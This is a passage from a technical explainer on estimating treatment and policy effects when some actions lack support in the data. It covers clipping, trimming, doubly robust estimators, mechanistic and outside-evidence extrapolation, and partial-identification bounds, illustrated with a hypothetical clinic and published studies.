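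Naimi and colleagues also applied the method to 7,923 pregnancies to study whether eating more vegetables prevents preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The regression estimate was 1.5 fewer cases per 100 women, with an interval from 0.03 to 2.9 fewer. The doubly robust estimate was 1.0 fewer, with an interval that included zero. They consider the results consistent, which is fair given the wide intervals, but the estimates might differ because they apply to different populations, as well as by chance.

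Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary regression with a separate intercept for each kind of case weights those cases in the same way. That is why, in the earlier example of a program that only tertiary hospitals adopted, the other hospitals contributed nothing to the estimated effect.

### Clipping

Clipping truncates weights at a fixed cap. With a cap of 10, the weight of severe patients on B falls from 50 to 10, and their contribution to the estimated recovery rate on B falls from 0.02 to 0.004. This lowers the estimate for B from 0.58 to 0.564. The estimate for A stays at 0.54 because its weights are all about 2 or less. The estimated difference between B and A is therefore 0.024.

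Clipping in effect gives B to only 20% of severe patients and counts the others' outcomes as zero, so the answer depends on how the analyst codes the outcome, as it did for unsupported actions. If the analyst estimates failure rates instead, B appears to raise the recovery rate by 18.4 points. Self-normalizing the clipped weights gives 13.1 points. Both figures are larger than the effect on any patient in the clinic. The self-normalized figure is too high because mild patients make up 95% of the weighted group on B but 80% of the group on A, which brings back the confounding the weights were meant to remove.

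Trimming and overlap weights would give the right answer if B had the same effect on everyone, but clipping would not. If B raised the recovery rate by 10 points in severe patients too, the clipped estimate would be 0.036 instead of 0.10.

In return, clipping lowers the variance, as truncation did in Spreafico's simulations. For the plain weighted estimator, the typical errors are as follows.

| Number of patients | Root mean squared error without clipping | With a cap of 10 |
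|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

Clipping helps until the clinic has about 3,700 patients. Beyond that, the bias of 0.016 matters more than the reduction in variance, so a sensible cap should rise with the sample size. An analyst can't calculate this crossover without knowing the recovery rate of severe patients on B, which is the rate that the data measure worst. (Training methods for language models clip similar ratios, mainly to limit how far each update moves the model.)

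### Changing the odds of treatment

The director could also ask about a smaller change in practice, such as the doubled odds of treatment described earlier. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, gives the formula for any multiplier δ. A propensity of e becomes

q = δe / (δe + 1 − e).

Propensities of 0 and 1 don't change, so positivity holds automatically. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a major advantage over the usual average effect.

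In the original clinic, where no severe patient gets B, doubling the odds of B raises mild patients' probability of getting it to 2/3. Their recovery rate rises from 0.65 to 0.667, and the clinic's overall rate rises from 0.58 to about 0.593. As δ increases further, the overall rate approaches 0.62, the result of giving B to all mild patients and A to all severe ones. None of these rates depends on the unknown u.

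Small propensities also produce less extreme weights. When δ is above 1, a treated patient's weight is δ / (δe + 1 − e), which can't exceed δ. If 2% of severe patients get B, doubling the odds gives each of those treated patients a weight of 1.96 instead of 1/0.02 = 50. The weights can get larger as δ grows, because the policy gets closer to giving B to everyone who has any chance of getting it.

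Kennedy used the method to study how imprisonment affects marriage among 4,781 young Americans with some history of delinquency. The usual comparison is between imprisoning all of them every year and imprisoning none of them, although some had almost no chance of going to prison and others were already serving long sentences. In the data, 29.4% were married at the end of the study. Kennedy estimated that this share would fall to 28.1% if the odds of imprisonment doubled and to 23.6% if they quadrupled, but would rise only to 29.7% if the odds were halved.

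Kennedy describes such effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. The clinic's director can't directly double the odds that each doctor will choose B, and the result wouldn't show which patients should get B. The method also needs good estimates of the propensities, because they define the new policy. A correct outcome model can't make up for wrong propensity estimates, as it can with a doubly robust estimate of the average effect. Related methods for continuous treatments shift each person's dose by a small amount.

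### How much can attendance at religious services change?

In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied whether going to religious services improves well-being. They followed 38,477 New Zealanders who did not attend services at the start of the study. Only 2–3% of non-attenders began attending monthly in any given year, so the researchers concluded that the data could not show what would happen if everyone attended.

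They instead divided each person's probability of *not* attending by five, at two points in the study. They call this an incremental propensity score intervention and cite Kennedy, but it is much stronger than multiplying the odds by five. It also raises a propensity of zero to 0.8, so it still requires positivity. The table compares the interventions at one time point if everyone has a 3% chance of attending.

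| Intervention | New chance of attending | Weight of a person who attends | Effective sample size, as a share of the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds of attending by 5 | 13% | 4.5 | 73% |
| Divide the chance of not attending by 5 | 81% | 27 | 4.6% |
| Divide the chance of not attending by 10 | 90% | 30 | 3.7% |
| Everyone attends | 100% | 33 | 3.0% |

Bulbulia and colleagues judged that the data supported the five-fold change but not the ten-fold one. By this rough calculation, both changes depend almost equally on the few people who started attending, and neither is far from "everyone attends". Their diagnostic uses weights near zero as a sign of poor support, and a non-attender's weight is 0.2 under the five-fold change and 0.1 under the ten-fold one. The different judgments may therefore depend more on the diagnostic's threshold than on a difference in the evidence. Still,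 4.6% of 38,477 is about 1,800 people, so the five-fold estimates may be usable.

Under the five-fold change, meaning and purpose rose by 0.085 standard deviations, sexual satisfaction by 0.086 and forgiveness by 0.075. Psychological distress barely changed. Bulbulia and colleagues state that these are the effects of a change in which most non-attenders would start attending, not the effects of making everyone attend. A two-fold change, which would raise a 3% chance to about 52%, gave smaller gains in the same three areas.

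### Is the new question worth answering?

The main defense of changing the estimand is that the original question may be a poor one. Li and colleagues argue that nobody would switch every patient to a treatment known to harm some of them, so the average effect over everyone may describe a policy no one would adopt. Overlap weights emphasize patients whose treatment doctors disagree about, and those patients may need research the most. In the clinic, doctors flip a coin for mild patients, and the estimate of 0.10 is the one they need.

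Another argument for trimming is that it can improve accuracy. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews attempts to reproduce experimental results from observational data and concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares adjusted estimates with an experimental result and finds that, without trimming, all of them were still somewhat too high.

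Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that the new estimate may not represent the population that policymakers care about. Trimming removes people whom current practice almost always or almost never treats, and a new policy may be meant to change that practice. If the clinic's director applied the trimmed estimate to every patient, the director would expect switching from A to B to bring 100 more recoveries per 1,000 patients. It would actually bring 40 more, and severe patients would do worse.

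Trimming can even hide evidence of harm. Among 10,000 patients, about 40 severe ones would get B. An analyst would estimate from their outcomes that the effect of B on severe patients is about −0.20, with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence against giving them B. Dropping these patients because of their large weights discards that evidence.

Whether to use the trimmed estimate depends on the decision. A doctor choosing for a patient who could reasonably get either drug can use it, but a committee deciding whether to extend B to new patients can't rely on it. Reporting separate results for well-covered and poorly covered patients helps both, even if the result for the poorly covered patients is very uncertain. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) similarly splits the average effect into two estimands and quantifies the uncertainty where overlap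 is limited.

### What to disclose

A study that trims its sample should say so next to the main result and name the population that the result describes. The product-release study is a good example. It states that its estimate applies only to the trimmed population, and reports that its cutoffs of 0.026 and 0.974 removed 32% of the observational sample (8% of treated units and 33% of untreated ones). It also gives the untrimmed results and applies the same cutoffs to the experimental data so that the two estimates describe similar populations.

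Readers also need to know who was excluded, described in terms a doctor can use, such as "severe patients" rather than "patients with propensities below 0.1". Overlap weights and residual-on-residual regression don't formally exclude anyone, so studies that use them should describe the weighted population and compare it with the original one. Studies that trim should also give results at several cutoffs, as Spreafico recommends for truncation.

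For clipping, the study should report the cap, the number of weights it changed and the mean weight before and after. In the clinic, the mean weight for B falls from 1 to 0.84, so the clipped estimate leaves out 16% of the target population. For a change in the odds of treatment, the study should report the resulting probabilities as well as δ, because "five times" can mean a rise from 3% to 13% if the analyst multiplies the odds of treatment by five, or to 81% if the analyst divides the probability of no treatment by five.

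## When can an outcome model predict beyond the data?

An outcome model is a fitted function that predicts the outcome from the case and the action. It can predict a recovery rate for severe patients on drug B even though the clinic has never given them B. The table compares two assumptions from earlier, a constant difference and a constant ratio of recovery rates, with two others. All four models reproduce the clinic's three observed recovery rates exactly, so we can't tell from the records which is right.

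| What the model keeps the same for mild and severe patients | Predicted recovery of severe patients on B | Recovery rate if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the recovery rates on B and A (additive model) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Ratio of the odds of recovery (logistic regression without an interaction) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Ratio of the recovery rates | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Ratio of the failure rates | 0.475 | 0.655 |

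The additive and logistic models agree only because of this clinic's numbers. Rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7 are symmetric around 0.5, so they change the log-odds by the same amount. The last two models disagree because one keeps the ratio of recovery rates constant and the other keeps the ratio of failure rates constant.

The four predictions in the last column could all be wrong even though they differ by less than 3 points. Severe patients are only a fifth of the clinic, so any disagreement about them is divided by five in that column. All four models also assume that a drug that helps mild patients helps severe ones too. If only 10% of severe patients recovered on B, the true rate would be 0.58 and all four predictions would be too high.

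A confidence interval measures only how much the estimate would vary between samples if the model were right. With 1,000 patients, the additive regression gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.69 for the recovery rate if everyone gets B. With 100,000 patients, the interval narrows to 0.635 to 0.645, but the true rate could still be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.76.

### Correcting a model with its own errors

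Where the records do contain the target policy's actions, an analyst can use them to correct the model. Let m̂(x, a) be the model's prediction and m(x, a) the true average outcome. Averaging the predictions over the target policy's actions gives a first estimate, whose error is the average of m̂ − m over those actions. Each recorded outcome shows how far off the model was for one case, and importance weights put those errors in the target policy's proportions. Adding the weighted errors gives the doubly robust estimator:

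(1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ × [Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

Survey statisticians proposed estimators of this form in 1976, according to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007). Dudík, Langford and Li brought the method to contextual bandits in 2011.

The name comes from a property of its bias. Suppose the analyst has to use an estimated propensity b̂ in place of the true propensity b. For a fixed outcome model, the bias is

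Σ p(x) π(a | x) × [1 − b(a | x) / b̂(a | x)] × [m̂(x, a) − m(x, a)].

For a supported action, the first bracket is zero if the propensity is right and the second is zero if the outcome model is right, so only one of the two needs to be right. For an unsupported action, b is zero, so the first bracket is 1. No recorded case corrects the outcome model, and its whole error goes into the estimate.

Sachdeva and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the estimator into two sums, one over supported actions and one over unsupported actions. Both sums contain predictions, but only the first contains corrections.

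Suppose a poor outcome model predicts a recovery rate on B of 0.5 for the clinic's mild patients and 0.4 for its severe ones. The average prediction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Mild patients on B actually recover at a rate of 0.7, so the model's predictions for them are too low by 0.2 on average. These patients make up 40% of the records and each has a weight of 2, so the correction is 0.4 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the estimate becomes 0.64. The correction removes the average error for mild patients but doesn't change the prediction for severe ones, so if the model had predicted 0.9 for severe patients, the estimate would have been 0.74.

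Sachdeva and colleagues tested how much the outcome model's quality matters by training policies on records with many unsupported actions. The doubly robust method did well when the outcome model was good. When they removed input features from that model, the method's learned policies got substantially worse. A method that limited how often a policy could take unsupported actions was unaffected, because it used no outcome model.

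### When both models are wrong

Small propensities can cause trouble even when every action has support. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, where the analyst sees only about half the outcomes. This is the same problem as estimating the average outcome on one drug when only some patients took it. Outcomes and propensities depend on four variables in simple ways, but the analyst gets four distorted versions of them. The usual linear and logistic regressions are therefore wrong, though not obviously. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance and its residuals looked ordinary.

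With 1,000 people per sample and both models wrong, the outcome regression alone had a root mean squared error of 1.72, compared with 157.21 for the doubly robust estimator. Correcting either model reduced the doubly robust estimator's error to 1.75 or less, consistent with the theory. Kang and Schafer concluded that using two wrong models is not necessarily better than using one.

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied in the same journal issue with *Comment*. They repeated the simulation and traced the worst errors to individual people. In one sample, the wrong propensity model gave one person a weight of 17,068 instead of the correct 38.7, and the doubly robust estimate for that sample was −2,213. They then hid the outcomes that Kang and Schafer's analyst could see and revealed the others. The table gives the root mean squared errors from both experiments, with 1,000 people per sample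 and both models wrong.

| Estimator | Original roles | Reversed roles |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Plain importance weighting | 204 | 2.5 |
| Self-normalized importance weighting | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Doubly robust, adding weighted errors | 84 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, fitting the outcome regression with the weights | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The figure of 84 differs from Kang and Schafer's 157 because both depend heavily on a few extreme samples. Robins and colleagues warn that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure such errors reliably.

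The outcome regression went from the best method to the worst. In the original experiment, the four variables almost completely determined the outcome, and the wrong regression happened to extrapolate well to people unlike those with observed outcomes. Robins and colleagues attribute this to luck or "cherry-picking". With real data, an analyst usually can't tell whether the regression will extrapolate as well, because when the weights are highly variable, few records carry the relevant information. Kang and Schafer's result is a good reason to distrust a doubly robust estimate with enormous weights, but it doesn't show that the regression is reliable.

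The form of the correction also matters. The version in the last row performed tolerably in both experiments. Porter similarly found that targeted maximum likelihood estimators, which adjust the outcome model itself, tend to be relatively robust to poor overlap. But Robins and colleagues note that some versions of these estimators can perform very badly when the weights vary widely.

They recommend trying many combinations of propensity and outcome models and checking how much the estimates vary. Under positivity, if a propensity model is right, every doubly robust estimate that uses it should converge to the same answer, whatever the outcome model. That fails in the clinic, where the four models in the first table would still give answers from 0.63 to 0.655 with correct propensities and unlimited data. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence, since the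 additive and logistic models agree on 0.64 and may both be wrong.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The standard error of a doubly robust estimate is usually calculated from the spread of individual patients' contributions to it. If the sample is missing the patients who would have the largest contributions, the spread, and therefore the standard error, will be too small.

In the earlier example of a clinic with 100 patients, where 2% of severe patients get B and 40% of them recover on it, about two thirds of samples contain no severe patient on B. In those samples, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.06, even with a correct outcome model and known propensities. The estimate's actual standard deviation across repeated samples is about 0.17.

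Tran, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust variance estimation and inference for causal effect estimation*, found the same problem in simulations with a correctly specified propensity model. When positivity violations were serious, standard intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Tran and colleagues propose calculating the expected variance for every patient, including those who didn't get the treatment. In the clinic, each severe patient would contribute 0.24 / 0.02 = 12 to the average variance, whether or not they took B. A very large standard error is also a warning of poor overlap. In the simulations, intervals from this method were conservative, and a modified bootstrap came closer to the intended coverage.

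The simulations concern rare treatments. When the propensity is exactly zero, the variance in Tran and colleagues' formula is infinite, which reasonably reflects that the clinic's records contain no information about u. An outcome model can still give a narrow interval, because its assumed form supplies the information that the records lack.

### What could justify an extrapolation?

Assuming a constant effect is the simplest way to link severe patients on B to the patients in the records, but the analyst needs a reason to expect the effect to be constant on a particular scale. Suppose B cures a quarter of the patients whom A would fail, whatever their severity, and harms nobody whom A would cure. B's failure rate is then 0.75 times A's in both groups, which gives the prediction of 0.475. A pharmacologist could argue for or against this claim about how the drug works. An analyst who chooses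 the additive model because it is the software's default gives the director no reason to expect a constant effect on that scale.

Smoothness is a weaker assumption. In the earlier example, severity is scored from 0 to 100 and the cutoff for B is 60. Suppose the recovery rate on B fell steadily from 0.9 at a score of 0 to 0.6 at 60. If the rate can't change by more than one percentage point per point of severity, it must be between 0.55 and 0.65 at a score of 65, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 at 90. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* uses this kind of limit to calculate bounds and to assess how fast outcomes would have to change to overturn a study's main finding.

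Fitted models pick one curve out of all those that remain possible, and the choice depends on the type of model:

- A linear model continues the trend, so it predicts 0.45 at a score of 90.
- A regression tree predicts the average of its last group. If that group covers scores from 50 to 60, the prediction is about 0.625 for everyone above 60.
- A neural network built from rectified linear units, a common type, is made of straight pieces. Far enough from the data it follows a straight line, whose slope can depend on details of training that the records barely constrain. Two networks may fit equally well below 60 and disagree widely at 90.

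Even the way an analyst sets up a tree can change its predictions. In the original clinic with two levels of severity, a standard tree splits patients by severity first, because that improves its predictions most. The severe patients all took A, so the tree can't then split them by drug, and it predicts 0.30 for them on B, the same as on A. If the analyst instead fits a separate tree for each drug, the tree for B is fitted only to mild patients, so it predicts 0.70 for severe patients too.

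### Using a mechanism where the data end

A scientific model of how a treatment works can be a better basis for extrapolation. In *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, Cao (2026) proposed using a doubly robust estimator for patients whose records support the treatment strategy and a mechanistic model for the rest.

Cao's example is estimating how much weight patients taking GLP-1 drugs for obesity would have lost after 78 weeks if they had stopped the drug at 26 weeks and not restarted. In the simulated data, patients who had lost at least 12% of their weight without stomach or bowel symptoms never stopped at 26 weeks. They made up about 11% of the 2,000 patients in each data set.

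The mechanistic model is an energy-balance equation:

rate of weight change = −[P × u + (β + k(u)) × x] / ρ.

In this equation, x is the change in weight since treatment began and u is exposure to the drug, from 0 to 1. P is the drug's reduction in daily energy intake, β is the change in energy use per kilogram, and ρ is the energy stored in a kilogram of body weight. The term k(u) is how strongly appetite rises as weight falls, and this response is weaker on the drug. Data from patients who never stop treatment help estimate P and the value of k on the drug. Their weight before treatment, together with records of similar patients who did stop, helps estimate k off the drug. The equation combines these estimates to predict how weight would change if the patients still on the drug stopped taking it.

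Cao fitted four versions of the model, most of which added a learned term to capture whatever the equation misses. For supported patients, the four versions' predictions were biased by −0.06 to −1.37 percentage points of weight loss. The doubly robust correction reduced every bias to at most 0.04 points in either direction, and the standard deviation across the versions fell from 0.66 to 0.03.

For unsupported patients, the true average loss was 5.67%, and a linear regression without the mechanism underestimated it by 0.49 percentage points. Cao reports the range of predictions from all models that fit the records and stay within a stated distance of the equation. When that distance matched the equation's true error, the range averaged 2.8 points wide and contained the true value in all 200 simulated data sets.

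These ranges are wide. The linear regression's error was well under half their width, although the regression gave only a single number, with no measure of how uncertain the extrapolation was. The simulation also favored the method, because the equation's error was one the learned term could represent, whereas in a real application the equation might be wrong in a way nobody thought to allow for.

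### Adding evidence from outside the records

Outside studies can supply the missing information when the analyst has no detailed equation. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, consider a clinic that wants to encourage testing for sexually transmitted infections. A trial had compared text messages offering home test kits with messages about walk-in testing. To create a positivity violation, they removed all the women from the trial data, leaving 1,016 men, and applied the results to a simulated clinic in which 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered kits got tested, compared with 21% of those sent messages about walk-in testing.

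The method fits a logistic regression to the men and adds terms for how women might differ in their usual rate of testing and in their response to the kits. The analyst gives each term a distribution based on other trials, related studies or expert opinion. The analyst then repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing new values from these distributions each time, so the final uncertainty includes uncertainty about the outside evidence.

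The first clinic's logistic prediction of 0.40 amounts to setting such a term to zero. If the analyst lets the log odds of recovery for severe patients on B be up to 1 higher or lower, their predicted recovery rate ranges from 0.20 to 0.64, and the predicted rate if everyone gets B ranges from 0.60 to 0.69.

Zivich and colleagues argue that common alternatives make stronger assumptions than theirs. Leaving gender out of the analysis implicitly assumes that the extra terms are zero. Studying only men makes the same assumption if the clinic then applies the result to women, but not if the report clearly limits its conclusion to men.

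They found that their method matched the full trial's result when the outside information was accurate, while neither alternative did. But the accurate information came from the women they had removed from the trial, so the test shows that the method works with good outside evidence but doesn't show how often researchers have such evidence.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues extended the method to continuous variables in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (2023). For example, it can be applied to an HIV trial that enrolled only patients with immune cell counts below some limit. Even if researchers knew exactly how the outcome varied with cell count up to the limit, many different curves could describe the relationship above it. The method assumes that the models the analyst considers include one that is correct for patients above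 the limit.

### What would show the model to be wrong?

Existing records can contradict a mechanistic model if the same parameters govern supported and unsupported patients. Cao's equation implies that patients who stop the drug eventually regain all the weight they lost, but the simulated patients kept some of it off. No version very close to the equation could fit the records, so the method rejected the exact equation in all 200 data sets. The records can't contradict the clinic's additive model in this way, because it always fits the observed groups perfectly.

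A change in practice allows a stronger test. If a drug shortage or a new insurance rule makes previously unsupported patients stop treatment, researchers can compare their outcomes with predictions made from the earlier records. This assumes that patients with the same history respond the same way in both periods. Cao shows that such a test can set a lower limit on the model's error but not an upper one. In the simulation, the test ruled out nothing beyond what the earlier records already had, because the equation's error also affected supported patients.

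The clinic's director could run a similar test by giving B to a few severe patients chosen at random. If their true recovery rate were 0.10, results from 20 of them would contradict the additive model's prediction of 0.40 about 87% of the time. The director would need about 750 severe patients on B to distinguish a rate of 0.40 from one of 0.35, and their recovery rate would then estimate u directly, with a standard error of less than 2 points.

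## What can be bounded when the effect cannot be estimated?

An outcome model gives a single prediction for u, the recovery rate of severe patients on drug B. The clinic's director could instead report every overall recovery rate compatible with the records and a few stated assumptions. This is called partial identification. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and James Robins had derived them independently in 1989.

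To derive the bounds, split the value of the target policy into supported and unsupported actions:

V(π) = Σ over supported pairs of p(x) π(a | x) μ(x, a) + Σ over unsupported pairs of p(x) π(a | x) m(x, a).

The records determine the first sum. In the second, the average outcomes m(x, a) are unknown, but they can't be below the lowest possible outcome, r_min, or above the highest, r_max. Setting them all to r_min gives the lower bound, and setting them all to r_max gives the upper bound. The first sum is the same in both, so

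width = (r_max − r_min) × D,

where D is the policy's support divergence, or its average probability of an unsupported action. If everyone gets B, the first sum is 0.56 and D is 0.2, which gives the earlier range of 0.56 to 0.76. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid without another assumption, because World 0 and World 1 both fit the records and produce the two endpoints.

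The method needs an outcome with known limits. If the director cared about the cost of treatment and that cost had no maximum, the method would give no upper bound. With a maximum of $100,000 per patient, the bounds would be $20,000 apart.

Manski's and Robins's original bounds are much wider because they drop exchangeability as well as positivity. The analyst then can't use the mild patients on B to predict how the mild patients on A would have done on B. In the clinic, 28% of patients took B and recovered, and 60% took A, so if everyone took B, the recovery rate could be from 0.28 to 0.88. If everyone took A, it could be from 0.30 to 0.70, so the effect of B is between −0.42 and 0.58. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, note that such bounds always include zero. Their own bounds keep exchangeability and drop only overlap, which puts the effect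 between 0.02 and 0.22 in the clinic. Bounds of this type can exclude zero when the poorly covered group is small compared with the part of the effect that the records identify.

### Choosing a policy without knowing its value

The director may only need to know which of two policies is better. The table compares giving B to everyone, which has a recovery rate of 0.56 + 0.2u, with the clinic's other options.

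| Alternative policy | Its recovery rate | Advantage of B for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.54 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| B for mild, A for severe | 0.62 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| A for mild, B for severe | 0.48 + 0.2u | Exactly 0.08 |

Giving everyone B produces a higher overall recovery rate than giving everyone A, whatever u is. Switching the mild patients to B adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the clinic's recovery rate, and switching the severe patients subtracts at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. But in the worst case no severe patient would recover, and the director might reasonably refuse to take that risk for the sake of the mild patients.

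The comparison with "A for mild, B for severe" has an exact answer even though neither policy's value is known. Both policies give B to severe patients, so u cancels and the difference is 0.08. Bounding the policies separately gives ranges of 0.56 to 0.76 and 0.48 to 0.68, which suggest a difference anywhere from −0.12 to 0.28. That range is too wide because it allows u to be 0 under one policy and 1 under the other, when u must have the same value under both.

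These comparisons rule out two of the four policies. The choice between the remaining two still depends on whether u is above 0.3. A cautious director could choose by the lower bound, which favors giving B only to mild patients.

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, states the general rule for comparing two policies, π and π₀. For each unsupported action, take the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two policies give it. The width of the bounds on the difference in value is

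(r_max − r_min) × the average over cases of Σ |π(a | x) − π₀(a | x)|,

with the sum running over unsupported actions. The difference is identified exactly when this width is zero. Suppose the director compares B for everyone with a policy that gives B to all mild patients and flips a coin for severe ones. The probabilities of B differ by 0.5 for a fifth of patients, so the width is 0.1, half as large as in the comparison with "B for mild, A for severe".

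Li applied the rule to software that picks a tool, such as a function to call, in response to a user's request. Li took the requests from a public benchmark and simulated the logs so that some tools were never tried. The study compared a learned policy with a simple baseline that matched the words of the request to the tool descriptions. In all five runs, neither policy's value was identified, nor was the difference between them.

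Li then changed the learned policy to copy the baseline unless the logs supported both policies' choices. This made the difference identifiable in all five runs. Replacing unsupported choices with "do nothing" did not, probably because it created new disagreements where both policies would have picked the same untried tool. Sampling error remained, however. The test sets held only 57 to 132 tasks, and a conservative confidence interval never showed that the modified policy was better than the baseline.

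### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

Worst-case bounds allow the recovery rate to fall from 0.7 to 0 between two patients who are almost equally ill. A limit on how fast the rate can change with severity, like the one in the earlier example, rules this out and narrows the bounds for the whole clinic.

Suppose a clinic scores severity from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly over the scale, and gives B only to some of those below 0.8. The recovery rate on B is 0.7 at every severity below the cutoff. A fifth of patients are above the cutoff, so the worst-case range for the recovery rate if everyone got B is again 0.56 to 0.76.

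Now assume that the rate changes by at most 1 per unit of severity, or 10 points for a difference of 0.1. At severity s above the cutoff, the rate must be within s − 0.8 of 0.7. For the sickest patients, this allows anything from 0.5 to 0.9. The largest possible contribution to the clinic-wide error in either direction is

∫ from 0.8 to 1 of (s − 0.8) ds = 0.02.

The overall rate is therefore between 0.68 and 0.72, and the width has fallen from 0.20 to 0.04. The table shows other limits.

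| Largest slope allowed | Recovery rate of the sickest patients on B | Recovery rate if everyone gets B | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.20 |

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, extend this calculation to many covariates. They use a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum whose terms must satisfy linear limits. For drug B, let tᵢ be a possible average outcome on B for patients like patient i, and let m̂ be an outcome model fitted to the supported patients. The lower bound comes from this problem:

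minimize (1/n) Σ π(B | xᵢ) tᵢ, summing over the unsupported patients, subject to

- tᵢ = m̂(xᵢ, B) for every supported patient,
- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of patients, where d is the distance between their covariates and L is the largest slope allowed,
- 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 for every patient.

Maximizing the same sum gives the upper bound. The analyst then adds the estimated contribution of the supported patients to both.

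With 10,000 patients there are about 50 million pairs, but Khan and colleagues prove that solving the program numerically is unnecessary. The lowest possible value for an unsupported patient i is the highest value of m̂(xⱼ, B) − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) among supported patients j, or zero if that is negative. Other unsupported patients can be ignored because going through one of them to reach a supported patient is never shorter than going directly, so it never gives a tighter limit.

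They tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page, where the company had shown articles at random. They simulated a more selective behavior policy that showed only the more promising half of the articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer visitors, which left 4% to 17% of visits with unsupported actions. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. The outcome model alone overestimated the click rate. With larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the fully random data.

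### Where could a slope limit come from?

The clinic's doctors give A at every severity, so A's recovery rates above 0.8 are known. If those rates never change faster than 1 per unit of severity, the director might assume the same of B's rates. Results from a hospital that uses B more widely could also suggest a limit, as could a specialist's knowledge of the illness. If organs start to fail at a certain severity, a steep drop in the recovery rate is plausible there.

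The slopes for B below the cutoff are a less reliable guide. Khan and colleagues treat the largest slope among supported cases as a minimum for L, because outcomes may change faster where there are no data. In the example, the recovery rate is flat below 0.8, so the largest observed slope is zero. Setting L to zero would simply extrapolate a flat outcome model, giving an overall rate of exactly 0.70 with no uncertainty about the unsupported patients.

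We can't use records from below the cutoff to verify a limit above it, for the same reason that we can't use the original clinic's records to distinguish World 0 from World 1. Doctors may have chosen the cutoff because they thought B stopped working there, which would be a reason to expect a change.

The data can still show that a limit is too strict. Khan and colleagues drew samples from a classification data set in which each action was a guess at the correct class. Among the supported cases, the fitted outcome model violated L = 1 in every sample of 10,000 cases, L = 2 in 89% of them, and L = 3 in none, though this doesn't prove that L = 3 holds for the unsupported cases.

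They therefore advise against committing to one value of L in advance. An analyst can instead calculate how large L could be before the decision changes. Suppose the director will adopt B for everyone only if at least 65% of patients would recover. The lower bound is 0.70 − 0.02L for moderate values of L, so it stays above 0.65 if L is below 2.5. At a slope of 2.5, the recovery rate would fall from 0.7 at the cutoff to 0.2 among the sickest patients. The director can discuss with doctors whether such a fall is plausible without having to explain L.

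With several covariates, L also depends on how the analyst measures distance, because a one-year difference in age and a one-unit difference in a blood test are not naturally comparable. With very many covariates, most patients are far from each other, so a slope limit rules out very little.

### Allowing for sampling error

The bounds so far assume unlimited records. With a finite sample, the analyst has to estimate their endpoints, and the estimated range can miss the true value even if every assumption holds. In the classification experiment, the worst-case range contained the true value in only 75% of samples of 1,000 cases, even after Khan and colleagues allowed an extra 0.01 on each side. With samples of 10,000 cases, this rose to 99%.

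Smoothness bounds are harder to estimate than worst-case bounds because they depend on the outcome model's value at particular points. Khan and colleagues show that, with five covariates, halving the typical error of smoothness bounds takes roughly 128 times as many records. Halving the typical error of worst-case bounds takes only four times as many.

Susmann and colleagues provide confidence intervals for worst-case bounds. They also let the analyst treat rare actions as unsupported by choosing a threshold c and applying the worst case wherever the propensity of either treatment is c or less. Raising c widens the bounds but reduces sampling error by removing the patients with the largest weights.

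Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the poorly covered group is. The table gives approximate widths of 95% intervals for the effect of B with 1,000 patients, assuming efficient estimators and a 10% recovery rate for severe patients on B.

| | Ordinary interval | Interval for the bounds, with severe patients treated as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients are 20% of the clinic, and 1 in 50 of them gets B | 0.16 | 0.31 |
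| Severe patients are 2% of the clinic, and 1 in 500 of them gets B | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In the first clinic, the bounds discard useful evidence about a large group. In the second, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no severe patient on B, and the worst case adds only 0.02 to the width of the bounds.

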